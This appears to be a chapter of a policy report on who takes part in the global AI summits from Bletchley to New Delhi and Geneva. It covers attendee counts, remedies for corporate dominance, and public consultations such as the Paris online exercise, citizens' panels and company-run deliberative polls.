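France widened the invitations for its February 2025 summit in Paris, and the think tank ORF Middle East counts more than 100 states and over 1,000 representatives. More people could help prepare this summit than the one at Bletchley, through a public consultation, working groups and a steering committee with members from outside government. But Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, judge that the working groups varied in their effect, and add that the organisers restricted access to the main summit.

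The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York that criticises the power of technology companies, says the same narrowing has happened throughout the series. It says hosts have consistently reserved the second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society present.

### The New Delhi summit

India's AI Impact Summit, which began on 16 February 2026 and lasted a week, was much more open. Any organisation could apply to hold a session, and IndiaAI, the government programme behind the summit, let charities, universities and professional associations apply to host official events beforehand. Hickok and colleagues, who work for a human rights coalition and a research centre at a Delhi law school, brought more than 400 people together at their own event. The general public could also attend.

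*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives the recorded attendance at the New Delhi summit as 600,000, compared with about 100 at Bletchley. The 600,000 may count people who came on several days more than once. Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a body that promotes open-source technology, was there all week. In *On the ground at India's AI Impact Summit*, she reports hearing rumours of 150,000 but being certain only of tens of thousands. On any of these figures, New Delhi was by far the largest summit of the series.

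Brock called the summit "a game of two halves", with an inclusive first few days. On the fourth day, when Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, spoke to heads of state and senior executives, the organisers did not admit civil society groups. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, welcomed the summit as the first in the series to drop the invitation-only rule, but pointed out the paradox that campaigners could attend a summit on democratising AI only until the chief executives arrived. According to Alanoca and Okolo, the dates overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, making it hard for many people to attend. The organisers put the summit's only all-women panel, where Nelson spoke, in a remote room in the last session of the last day.

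Security can justify limiting access to a hall full of heads of state, but it doesn't explain why executives could pass the security checks and campaigners could not.

The most detailed evidence about who ran the week comes from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group founded by Apar Gupta. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) presents an analysis of the programme's 793 public events by organiser. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations organised another 35%. If these groups don't overlap, about 200 events remained for everyone else. The programme had a roundtable for chief executives and a plenary for leaders, but nothing of similar rank for unions or human rights groups. Gupta also reports a rough keyword count, in which words such as "innovation", "growth"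 and "scale" were common across the agenda, while "human rights", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the main plenaries.

Sorting events by organiser makes sense because the organiser usually chooses the speakers and the question. But it counts a small workshop and the chief executives' roundtable equally, which probably understates the companies' influence. It also groups academic institutions close to the government with the government, and someone else might classify them differently. Gupta doesn't explain how the analysts counted events with several organisers. The keyword count is weaker because it compares common words across the whole agenda with words missing from plenary titles, a different and much smaller body of text, and because speakers can discuss bias in a session about scale. The article also appeared the day before the summit opened, so it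 describes the plan and not who spoke.

Amber Sinha, who runs a European network of digital rights groups, suggests a different explanation for the programme in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (2026). Sinha thinks France and India both treated their summits as trade fairs to attract private investment. India expected more than $200 billion over the following two years. If Sinha is right, the companies did not have to capture the agenda, because the host was already trying to please them. This matters for any test of insider dominance because a government can be an interested party too.

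### Testing the charge on the Bletchley list

Anyone with a guest list can start to test for insider dominance, and a convener can do so before sending the invitations. The first step is to classify participants by employer and funding. The tester can then compare how many seats, speaking slots and drafting roles each group had, look for conflicts of interest and check whose proposals made it into the final text. Bletchley is a good meeting to test because the government published the names of the organisations due to attend.

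The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 120 entries under four headings: 46 for academia and civil society, 40 for industry, 27 for governments and 7 for multilateral organisations. Britain, the host, is not listed. Industry made up a third of the entries, and academia and civil society slightly more.

The government's headings are only a starting point, because they don't always match who runs or pays for an organisation. Cohere for AI appears under academia and civil society, but it was the research arm of Cohere, a company with its own entry under industry. Technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, which also appears under civil society, as do the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which are state bodies. Some errors run in the opposite direction. EleutherAI, under industry, was a non-profit research group. Sorting all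 120 by who runs or founded them gives this result:

| Type of organisation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, their trade bodies and groups they run or founded | 38 | 32% |
| Governments, state agencies and intergovernmental bodies | 38 | 32% |
| Other research institutes, charities and campaigns | 25 | 21% |
| Universities and parts of universities | 17 | 14% |
| Grant-makers | 2 | 2% |

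Eleven organisations change groups, but the companies' share hardly changes. Companies make up 46% even of the 82 organisations that are not state bodies, so on seats alone they did not dominate Bletchley. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found a sharper imbalance within industry, where 20 of the 40 entries were headquartered in the United States.

The list supports part of the letter's complaint. It includes no trade union or consumer organisation, although groups of both kinds signed the letter and represent people whom AI affects at work or in shops and banks. The stronger claim, that the government had shut out its critics, has less support. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla signed the letter and are on the list, which also includes the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group known for its work on biased facial recognition. The signatories described civil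 society's involvement as "selective and limited", which was more accurate than some of their later comments. The UK government (2023) last updated its summit page, which included the list, on 31 October, the day after the letter came out, so the signatories had little chance to check it.

The next step is to compare who was invited with what they could do there. The list names organisations but no people, so an outsider has to use other evidence to find out who spoke and for how long. There were 120 organisations and Clifford had expected about 100 people, so hardly any can have brought a large delegation unless the meeting grew. Civil society and academia made up over a third of the organisations, but if the AI Now Institute is right, they were a tiny minority on the second day, when leaders met the companies. Only governments signed the Bletchley declaration, and *Multilateralism in the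 Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the same was true of all the summits' final texts. The companies therefore had no formal role in drafting the declaration either, but they had better access than any campaigner to the people who did.

These changes are more informative than any single percentage, because nobody can say what share of seats would be fair. A group whose share grows as the meeting gets closer to a decision probably has more influence than its number of seats suggests.

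Conflicts of interest are almost impossible to find in an attendee list without names. Classified by employer, George Church would have counted as an academic at the 2016 Harvard genome meeting, although he had co-founded a company that made DNA. The Bletchley list includes "Stanford University" and "University of Oxford" but no information on whether their guests owned shares in or consulted for AI companies.

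Some of the invited organisations have publicly known ties. Google and Google DeepMind have separate entries, and Google was a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that also has an entry. Open Philanthropy, one of the two grant-makers on the list, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and also funded several of the listed research groups that study extreme risks. The guests therefore had fewer independent sources of money than 120 entries might suggest, although funding doesn't dictate a researcher's opinion, and many of the research groups it funded wanted tighter rules for the companies. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups, so the organisers should also declare their interests.

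The last question is whose proposals survived, and for Bletchley the answer is mixed. The declaration mentions bias, privacy and human rights, which the letter's signatories cared about, but its commitments concern the most advanced systems. Governments then set up AI safety institutes and commissioned an international scientific report on advanced AI. The programme of the later Paris summit included the future of work. The signatories may have helped bring that about, or France may simply have wanted it, since Velasco and colleagues note that each summit has largely followed its host's national priorities.

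The industry's influence is equally hard to trace. Companies generally prefer voluntary promises to laws, and the summits have produced voluntary promises. The AI Now Institute complains that this gives an illusion of progress while business continues as usual. But Sunak had already said that Britain would not rush to regulate, so the companies may not have needed to persuade him. A fair test would compare what each group proposed in writing beforehand with the first draft and the final text, and would give most weight to cases where the host changed its position. The British government published a summary of its consultations before the summit but not successive drafts of the declaration, so outsiders can't make the full comparison.

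The public evidence shows that the workers' and consumers' organisations had no place at Bletchley, and it suggests that companies had better access to the leaders than anyone else outside government. It doesn't establish that companies controlled the summit.

### Why counting heads misleads

A head count treats people in the same category as if they wanted the same thing. Conjecture, a small company whose chief executive was campaigning for strict limits on AI, counts as industry along with Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Ten rival companies may also offset one another's influence on some questions and agree completely on others, but the count is the same in both cases.

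A convener can also make a meeting look balanced by inviting like-minded guests within a category. For example, a host who wants 40% of guests to come from civil society can fill those places with policy institutes that agree with the host, and outsiders who look only at the totals won't notice. This may happen unintentionally, since organisers invite people they know, and officials who work on AI mostly know other people who work on AI.

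High turnout can mislead even more than low turnout. At New Delhi, the visitors' part in the decisions did not grow with their number, although companies must have been a tiny proportion of all the visitors and the summit would have seemed the most democratic of the series if judged by turnout. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which civil society gets more invitations to speak on panels but remains largely outside agenda-setting and decision-making.

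Counting can also make companies look weaker than they are. Governments depend on AI companies for facts about systems that officials have not seen, so an executive who explains what a new model can do influences the discussion without asking for anything. Cutting the companies' seats from forty to ten would hardly reduce this influence, but inviting independent researchers who have tested the same models would do more.

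Counting participants is still useful. An outsider can do it in an afternoon, and it reveals gaps, such as the lack of unions at Bletchley, that no argument about subtle influence can explain away.

### Competing remedies

Most critics agree that hosts should invite a better mix of people, but they disagree on how to achieve it.

Reserving seats for groups such as unions and consumer organizations is the simplest remedy, and outsiders can easily check that the seats were filled. If the host picks the occupants, it can choose the mildest critic available, so it is better to let the groups elect their own representatives, as union federations already do for other bodies. Velasco and colleagues consider having a committee of governments and outside groups set the summits' agenda, but warn that this can fail if the outsiders are "merely token participants" without real influence. A meeting of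 100 people that reserves ten seats for civil society must also turn away ten others, possibly including the engineers who could have answered the civil society delegates' questions.

Hickok and colleagues propose "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. At most of the summits, campaigners and academics have met at their own events while governments negotiated elsewhere, and no one was required to pass conclusions between the two. Mingled tracks would directly address the problem in New Delhi, where campaigners could choose from hundreds of sessions but could not join the government negotiations.

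Governments might respond to the presence of outsiders by moving the real bargaining into private talks beforehand. A host could reduce this risk by letting a few outsiders comment, but not vote, in the session where officials go through the draft, and by reserving the most sensitive items for governments alone.

Publishing the selection criteria takes little effort and would let outsiders compare the guests with the reasons for inviting them, though it wouldn't add any seats. A host could say, for example, that it will invite companies that have trained a model above a certain size, researchers who have published tests of such models, and organisations whose members will have to work with them. Anyone who fits the description but isn't invited can then ask why. Hosts could write criteria to fit guests they already have in mind, so it helps if they publish the criteria before the invitations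 go out. It also helps if they publish the final list, with people's names, employers and funding, several weeks before the meeting. Britain last updated its list on the eve of the summit, too late for anyone to object usefully.

Velasco and colleagues make the most elaborate proposal, which is nearly the opposite of mixing. They want to split the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of the most advanced AI and include a core group of countries, possibly chosen for their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts and regulations. Velasco and colleagues suggest 15 countries and the European Union as potential members. The leading AI companies would also join, as observers if only states can be members. Track 2 would discuss how AI can serve the public interest, with a wider range of countries and voices. The Track 1 countries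 would set the agenda for Track 1, and the host would set the agenda for Track 2.

Their main argument is that small groups reach agreements and large ones tend to water them down. Bletchley and Seoul offer some evidence for this. They had 28 participants each and produced a joint declaration and a set of company promises. In Paris, where the agenda was broader, more than 60 countries endorsed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused, reportedly in part because it referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. New Delhi is evidence against the argument, because more than 90 countries signed the declaration there, including the United States and China. But that declaration was voluntary, and Hickok and colleagues complain that it doesn't address human rights or set up a way to track the promises. Inviting more countries may mean settling for a vaguer agreement.

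The objection to the two-track plan is that it benefits its proposers. Two of its 30 co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would gain a place on Track 1, the track that makes the decisions. Eight of the co-authors' employers, including Google DeepMind, are on the Bletchley attendee list. None of the co-authors lists a union or a consumer group as an employer, and Track 1 has no place for either. A steering committee drawn from Track 1 members would also help choose who attends Track 2.

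The same objection applies to nearly every other remedy. The TUC asked for more seats for workers' representatives, which it supplies. Hickok and colleagues call for support for the kind of multistakeholder work that their own organisations do. Two of them work at the Global Network Initiative, which by September 2026 was recruiting members for its own AI policy working groups (Tewari, 2026, *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications*). People who ask for better representation usually want it for themselves, which is not shameful.

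A self-interested proposal can still be right, so it makes more sense to ask whether someone with nothing to gain would accept the reason for each seat. Velasco and colleagues justify including the companies because they develop advanced AI. Almost anyone could accept this as a reason to hear from them, since ministers can't govern systems that nobody in the room understands, but it doesn't justify excluding everyone else outside government. Workers whom AI may replace have an equally strong reason to attend, and they could have the same observer status as the companies without slowing the negotiations much. That change would make the plan considerably easier to defend.

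Some critics doubt that attending is worthwhile. Before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute asked whether civil society groups should engage, because they might achieve more through national and local campaigns, such as those against data centres. A critic who attends may also lend respectability to conclusions they couldn't change. The institute decided to use the summit's publicity to challenge its themes, and noted that Bletchley's focus on future dangers had ended up provoking a heated debate about present ones. If well-informed critics turn down an invitation, the host should find out whether they object to the subject or to the terms of attendance.

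### The plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the minister who announced the date, made this call at a UN meeting in July. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a series of preparatory events and consultations called Road to Geneva will be open to businesses, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who directed CERN, will help shape the summit and bring in participants. Officials made two announcements in August but did not explain in either how they will choose among the people who want to attend.

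Funding can create conflicts of interest. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Office of Communications said the government expected to fund the summit from existing budgets, third-party contributions and sponsorship. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs and states that financial contributions will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. This is a better rule than many private forums have, but it would be more convincing with a public list of the sponsors and the places each receives.

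The rule covers money, but organisations can influence an agenda in other ways. digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* describes the association, many of whose members are companies, as an official partner of the summit. The association is drafting a national action plan on AI through a process that it calls publicly participatory. Its *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* reports that the association expects this plan to be instrumental in shaping the summit's agenda. This expectation may be optimistic, and outsiders could check it by comparing the plan with the official programme when it appears.

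The summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual UN conference in Geneva, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Alanoca and Okolo report that almost half of the speakers at the 2025 conference came from technology companies, and they fear a repeat. They also point out that Geneva is very expensive and that many people from poorer countries will have trouble getting visas. If a host invites a campaigner from Nairobi but doesn't pay for the hotel, that can effectively exclude them.

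Consultations for the 2027 Geneva AI summit began well. On 1 April 2026 the ICT4Peace foundation co-hosted a roundtable to advise the Swiss government, and it also collected written comments online. By the time it wrote its report, 55 people or organisations had responded, 52 of them with substantive answers. Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* records that about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society attended the roundtable. They discussed the summit's aims more than a year in advance. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes another workshop, in which civil society groups, researchers, companies and governments from five regions worked through the summit's priorities and process.

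The invitation to the roundtable was private, however, and the organisers applied the Chatham House Rule to the online comments as well as to the meeting. Written comments need that protection much less than conversation does, and without it outsiders could see whether a proposal on the Geneva agenda came from a sponsor, a ministry or a charity. The organisers could still ask the 52 for permission to publish their comments.

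## Gathering public input in time to matter

An online call for comments, like the one for the Geneva roundtable, mostly reaches people who already know that a summit is coming. A convener who wants to hear from anyone else has to find them and decide how much to tell them before asking what they think. The common methods differ mainly on these two points. They also take anywhere from a few days to more than a year, so a convener who starts a slow one late will get careful answers only after the guests have settled the questions.

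### Four methods

Anyone who finds the page can join an open online consultation. Organisers usually explain little beyond the question, and participants post proposals, vote on other people's, or both. The method costs little, works with thousands of people and sometimes produces ideas that no organiser would have put in a questionnaire. But nobody knows how the people who took part differ from those who didn't, so a result such as "80% agreed" describes only the participants.

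An opinion poll puts the same questions to people chosen to resemble the population. A random sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, and an open consultation can't claim that accuracy even with 100,000 responses. Connected by Data is a British non-profit that campaigns for a public say over data and AI. Its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) cites a global KPMG survey in which 70% of people saw AI regulation as a necessity, and British surveys in which the share of people who wanted AI laws rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. If a forum's guests all prefer voluntary promises, figures like these can show them that most people want regulation. The figures don't show which law people want, and many respondents had probably never thought about it before the interviewer asked.

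A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen partly by lot, who hear from experts for several days, deliberate and write recommendations in their own words. Organisers typically send invitations to random addresses, then choose among the volunteers so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. People often call a large panel a citizens' assembly. The budget covers travel, pay and facilitators. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the House of Commons commissioned, had 108 members and cost about £520,000, or nearly £5,000 a member.

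A panel's size matters less for precision than for reducing the chance that it misses a view entirely. If one person in ten holds an opinion, the chance that a random group of *n* people includes nobody who holds it is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 31% for a panel of 11 and about 1.5% for an assembly of 40.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, which combines a poll with a panel. Researchers question a random sample, give its members balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the subject in small groups and put questions to experts, and then ask the original questions again. A control group answers both times without the discussion, so that researchers can separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of news in the meantime. The result is a set of percentages from before and after the discussion. Participants can only support or reject proposals that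 the organisers have drafted, whereas panel members write their own text.

| Method | Who takes part | What they are told | What it produces | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open online consultation | Anyone who finds it | Usually just the question | Proposals and votes | Low, apart from sorting the replies |
| Opinion poll | A sample that resembles the population | Nothing beyond the question | Percentages | Low to moderate |
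| Citizens' panel | Volunteers chosen partly by lot | Several days of evidence | Recommendations in the members' words | High for each person |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, plus a control group | Briefing papers and expert answers | Percentages before and after | High, though lower online |

### The consultation before the Paris summit

The largest public exercise tied to an AI summit so far was an open online consultation held in the autumn of 2024, before the Paris summit of February 2025. Five organisations ran it: the university Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, the think tank The Future Society, France's national digital council and the online consultation platform Make.org. They asked, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" Participants could post a short proposal and vote on other people's, choosing for, against or neutral.

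The organisers' report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), counts 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes, or about ten votes per participant. The organisers accepted 502 proposals. They classed a proposal as consensus if more than 60% of votes favoured it, and as controversial if fewer than 60% did and more than 15% opposed it. They then grouped similar proposals, dropped those near the boundaries and ended with 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones.

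Most participants wanted firmer control of AI. In the online results of *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, 86% agreed with monitoring the spread of AI and defining its role in society, 85% with common global ethics and governance, and 81% with stronger legal frameworks. They also supported using AI for medical diagnosis and wanted labels on AI-generated content. The proposals alone would have overstated support for AI in administration. The largest group, 56 proposals, were for using AI to simplify paperwork, but voters split 43% to 43% on one participant's suggestion to use it for all administrative procedures.

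Another 14 proposals called for people to stop using AI. One of these had 49% support and 39% opposition, and another, for an outright ban, had 44% support and 38% opposition. The organisers' rule reasonably classed both as controversial, and the voters were self-selected, so the results can't show that half of France wants a ban. But the idea disappeared at the next stage even though both proposals had more supporters than opponents. The organisers' announcement, *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, lists five priorities for the summit, none of which is about whether to stop anything.

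Those priorities came with deliverables such as a "GreenAI Leaderboard" and a report card on companies' commitments. The organisers had also consulted more than 200 experts, and they merged the two sets of results, so a reader can't tell which deliverables the public asked for. Few people voting on one-sentence proposals would suggest a leaderboard. Constance Bommelaer de Leusse of the École normale supérieure, one of the partners, later pointed out that experts and citizens had agreed on most things, which, according to the Conseil national du numérique's *IA : la voie citoyenne*, showed that citizens have good instincts. By that standard, the public's views are welcomed as sound when experts already hold them, which is when consulting the public adds least.

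The organisers presented the results on 9 December 2024. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, thanked the participants and said she was glad they were calling for action, "because it is the aim of the Summit". There is little record of what happened to the results after that. The summit's official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* mentions that respondents "across the world" did not want to be passive consumers of AI and wanted a part in its design and governance. This may refer to the consultation, although the organisers ran it only in English and French, according to their launch notice, *AI and Democracy*.

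The summit's final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada's office published in full, doesn't mention the consultation. It covers several subjects that participants cared about, including jobs, the environment and the integrity of information, but contains nothing specific on protecting personal data or labelling AI-generated content, both of which were among the 15 popular ideas. The overlap is weak evidence that the consultation influenced the statement, because the French government had organised its preparations around themes such as work and the public interest before anyone voted.

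The dates make it unlikely that the consultation had much influence. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who co-chaired the working group on governance, report in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations met for seven months. The meetings must therefore have started by July 2024, about two months before the consultation opened and five months before its results came out. Konstantinos Komaitis writes in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) that only governments contributed to the final communiqué. An official may have changed a sentence after reading the results, but none of the 11,661 participants could find out.

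### The People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel on AI of 2023 was much smaller, with 11 members of the public chosen by lot to reflect a mix of backgrounds. Connected by Data recruited them to follow the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London during the week of the Bletchley summit. For four days they listened to talks, questioned speakers and deliberated with the help of professional facilitators. They did not attend the summit.

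Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI that included citizens, training for workers whose jobs would change, and a national citizens' assembly with the power to act. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023), the members were glad that speakers had talked about the creative industries, education, jobs and elections, and that the Bletchley declaration acknowledged the importance of safety.

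That last remark shows that the panel did not influence the declaration, because its members were in effect reviewing a finished text. A panel that met for four days alongside a summit could hardly have done anything else, whereas the residents' board in Cambridge in 1976 had four months and reported to a council that was waiting to vote.

The panel may have done more for later organisers than for ministers. By September 2024 Connected by Data was promoting a set of options for global deliberation on AI. One of them, described in its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), was to hold regional panels before a summit and send members of the public to it as delegates, which would fix both of the 2023 panel's main handicaps. The national assembly that the panel wanted hasn't been set up. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 report that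 still called for a permanent one and cited a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

### Exercises that AI companies paid for

The company exercises have had more money and better samples than the summit ones. The companies also control the products, so they could adopt the public's answer the next day.

Meta has worked with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University on deliberative polls that it calls Community Forums. The first, in late 2022, asked more than 6,000 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality. The next, in October 2023, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. After deliberating, majorities thought it acceptable for chatbots to use past conversations to improve their answers, and to behave like humans, provided users knew about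 it. Meta said the results would inform its work. Its assistant later gained a memory, but so did the assistants of competitors, which had not held such a forum. The change is therefore poor evidence that the participants influenced Meta.

This exercise was somewhat useful because the samples were large and the before-and-after design shows how much people changed their minds. But participants answered questions about features that Meta already wanted to build. In 2025 the Stanford laboratory moved to an industry-wide forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, with Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joining Meta. Shared sponsorship makes it harder for any one company to steer the questions, but it does little to ensure that the forum includes questions no sponsor wants to ask.

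In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic decisions about how AI should behave. Almost 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The company said at the start that the results would not bind it. In January 2024 it reported lessons from the projects, including that one team had found opinions changing from day to day and that people with poor internet access were hard to reach. The visible results were a set of prototypes and a small new team at OpenAI to carry on the work.

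That work led in August 2025 to a survey whose effects outsiders can check more easily. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond, and compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the published rules for the models' behaviour. The judgments mostly agreed with the rules. Where they didn't, OpenAI announced which changes it would adopt and which it wouldn't. The company still chose the questions and assessed its own work, but anyone can compare the rules before and after.

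Anthropic came closest to letting the public write the rules. The company trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what the principles should be. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a tool that lets people vote on each other's short statements and finds those that groups with different opinions all support. Researchers turned the best-supported statements into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and trained another on Anthropic's own version for comparison.

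About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories. The researchers made many choices, such as merging duplicates, rewording statements and recruiting only people with some familiarity with the technology. Still, the experiment was evidence against the common objection that rules from the public would make a model worse.

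The experiment also changed a product, which hardly any exercise of this kind has done. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. One principle from 1,000 people is a small result, but outsiders can verify it. It is unclear whether Anthropic still uses this approach. Its own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, and they described seeking comments from experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology.

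None of these companies asked the public whether to build more powerful models, or how quickly. A closed forum of company leaders and ministers is likely to spend its time on those questions.

### Assemblies on AI in 2025 and 2026

Citizens' assemblies could take up those larger questions, and campaigners have wanted a worldwide one on AI for several years. A standing Global Citizens' Assembly was launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from governments including Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race*. But the 105 people from around the world who began work on 17 January 2026 were assigned food and climate change, as Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) reports. The AI assembly was still at the fundraising stage. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26*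 says the group helped the Iswe Foundation with a plan to pay for it.

Some of the same people have since proposed something looser. On 6 July 2026, the day the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, they published a white paper on a "citizens' track" (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). Local groups everywhere could hold their own assemblies, and the campaigners hope to persuade the UN and the hosts of the 2027 Geneva summit to create "docking points", where officials would have to hear and consider the results (Davies, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*). The proposal sensibly focuses on the missing connection to people with power. There are already plenty of public participation exercises, and the campaigners' case book describes more than 80.

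The plan for community assemblies is short of time and money. In Connected by Data's *Tim weeknotes* (2026), written at the end of July, Tim Davies hoped that hundreds of assemblies would feed into the next UN dialogue. He saw the period up to June 2027 as the opportunity to do this, but said the next steps had no dedicated budget. If the money arrives in spring 2027, the assemblies will meet while officials are finishing their drafts.

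A Swiss citizens' assembly finished early enough to inform the Geneva summit. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on 40 residents of the French-speaking region who met in November 2025, and on a survey of 734 people there. Adding the survey was a good choice because it lets readers see whether the 40 began with unusual opinions. The assembly's 20 proposals came out in February 2026, 16 months before the summit. They come from one part of one country, and the summit's organisers would still have to decide to use them.

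### How consultations fail

In Paris, public input arrived after the agenda was fixed. To check for this problem, a reader needs to know when the working groups first met, when they received the public's answers and when the drafters finished. If the convener doesn't publish these dates, press releases often contain enough to work them out. France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, CIANum, later did better. It opened a consultation on 9 December 2025, while it was still deciding its programme for 2026, and promised to base that year's opinions on the 6,122 responses.

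People find it hard to comment on plans that don't exist yet, so an early consultation may produce only general hopes and fears. A convener can deal with this by asking the public first for questions and later for comments on a draft.

Sponsors can also shape the answers through the question. The Paris organisers asked how AI could serve the public good, which assumes that it can. Participants could reject that premise because they answered in an open text box, as the 14 proposals to stop using AI show. Respondents to a poll or a deliberative poll can't do that unless the researchers include the option. The Paris report continued the framing in essays on each theme, which appear among the results. For instance, participants were divided over using AI in schools, and the essay that follows quotes a French Senate report's statement that the question "is no longer whether to make room for AI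 in education".

Readers can check a consultation's framing by looking at the exact question, the briefing papers and whether people could answer "none of these" or "don't build it". It also helps to know who paid. The insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent supported the Paris exercise, which is not a problem in itself. But one proposal on the results page, which favoured training people to use AI at work and did not do well in the voting, appears under the name "Axa". It may have come from the company or from someone with that first name, and it is hard to tell which because anyone could post under any name.

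Unrepresentative participation is easier to detect if the organisers publish who took part, as the Paris organisers did. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the French population aged 16 and over. People aged 25 to 44, who will live and work with AI for longer, cast 18% but make up 29%. An assembly of about 70 students, which ENS-PSL helped to organise in Paris around the time of the summit, skewed young instead. It could represent students at a few elite institutions but hardly anyone else.

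A panel can match the census on age and still overrepresent enthusiasts, since people who accept an invitation to spend four days discussing AI are probably more interested in politics, or in AI, than their neighbours. To deal with this, the organisers of Climate Assembly UK asked volunteers how worried they were about climate change and chose members so that their levels of concern matched those in polls of the public. Readers can check whether an assembly on AI took the same step.

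The most common failure is probably that nobody has to reply to the public's recommendations. Bouverot's polite thanks to the Paris participants committed her to nothing. One way to judge an exercise is to check whether its organizers promised beforehand to answer each recommendation by a set date, and whether they did. Members of the public can also judge the replies. After France's citizens' convention on climate of 2019 and 2020, its members met again and rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

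### Whether a panel without power is worth holding

Supporters of panels think a panel can do some good even if its recommendations aren't binding. Its members learn about a subject that affects them and can take that knowledge home. Martine D., a citizen drawn by lot to join an AI commission of France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, said she had been apprehensive about such a complex subject but had found the hearings formative. Journalists and opposition politicians can also use a panel's report against a government that ignores it. In their white paper, Davies and colleagues count such gains in people's agency as a goal in themselves, alongside any effect on policy.

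Sherry Arnstein, an American who had worked on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, gave the classic reply in 1969. She ranked participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and put consultation on the fourth, among the forms of tokenism. She argued that asking for people's opinions without sharing power lets officials claim to have considered all sides while nothing changes. On this view, the sponsor values the panel mainly because it has no power. Hickok and colleagues make a related complaint about New Delhi, where they say the terms of inclusion "weren’t negotiated; they were granted".

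Giving panels more power would not satisfy every critic. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that once a panel's members have heard the evidence, they no longer think like the rest of the public, so other citizens have no particular reason to accept the panel's conclusions as their own. If a forum adopted a panel's report wholesale, everyone outside both groups would have a second set of people deciding for them. This is a strong argument against letting 40 people decide whether a country should build a technology, but a much weaker one against letting them put questions and objections to forum members who would otherwise hear none.

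The dispute is largely about what the panel replaces. The People's Panel barely weakened the public's position at Bletchley, because the government had never planned to give the public a seat. But a company that cites its own deliberative poll when it lobbies against a law is substituting the participants for legislators whom the whole country elected. Outsiders can check for this by reading what the sponsor later tells regulators and seeing whether it cites the exercise as a reason for them to do less.

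A panel attached to a forum without legal power can't have legal power either. The convener can still treat the panel's members as well as it treats the guests, by showing them the draft while the guests can still change it and sending one or two of them to the session where the guests revise it.

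## Stating what was agreed and for whom it speaks

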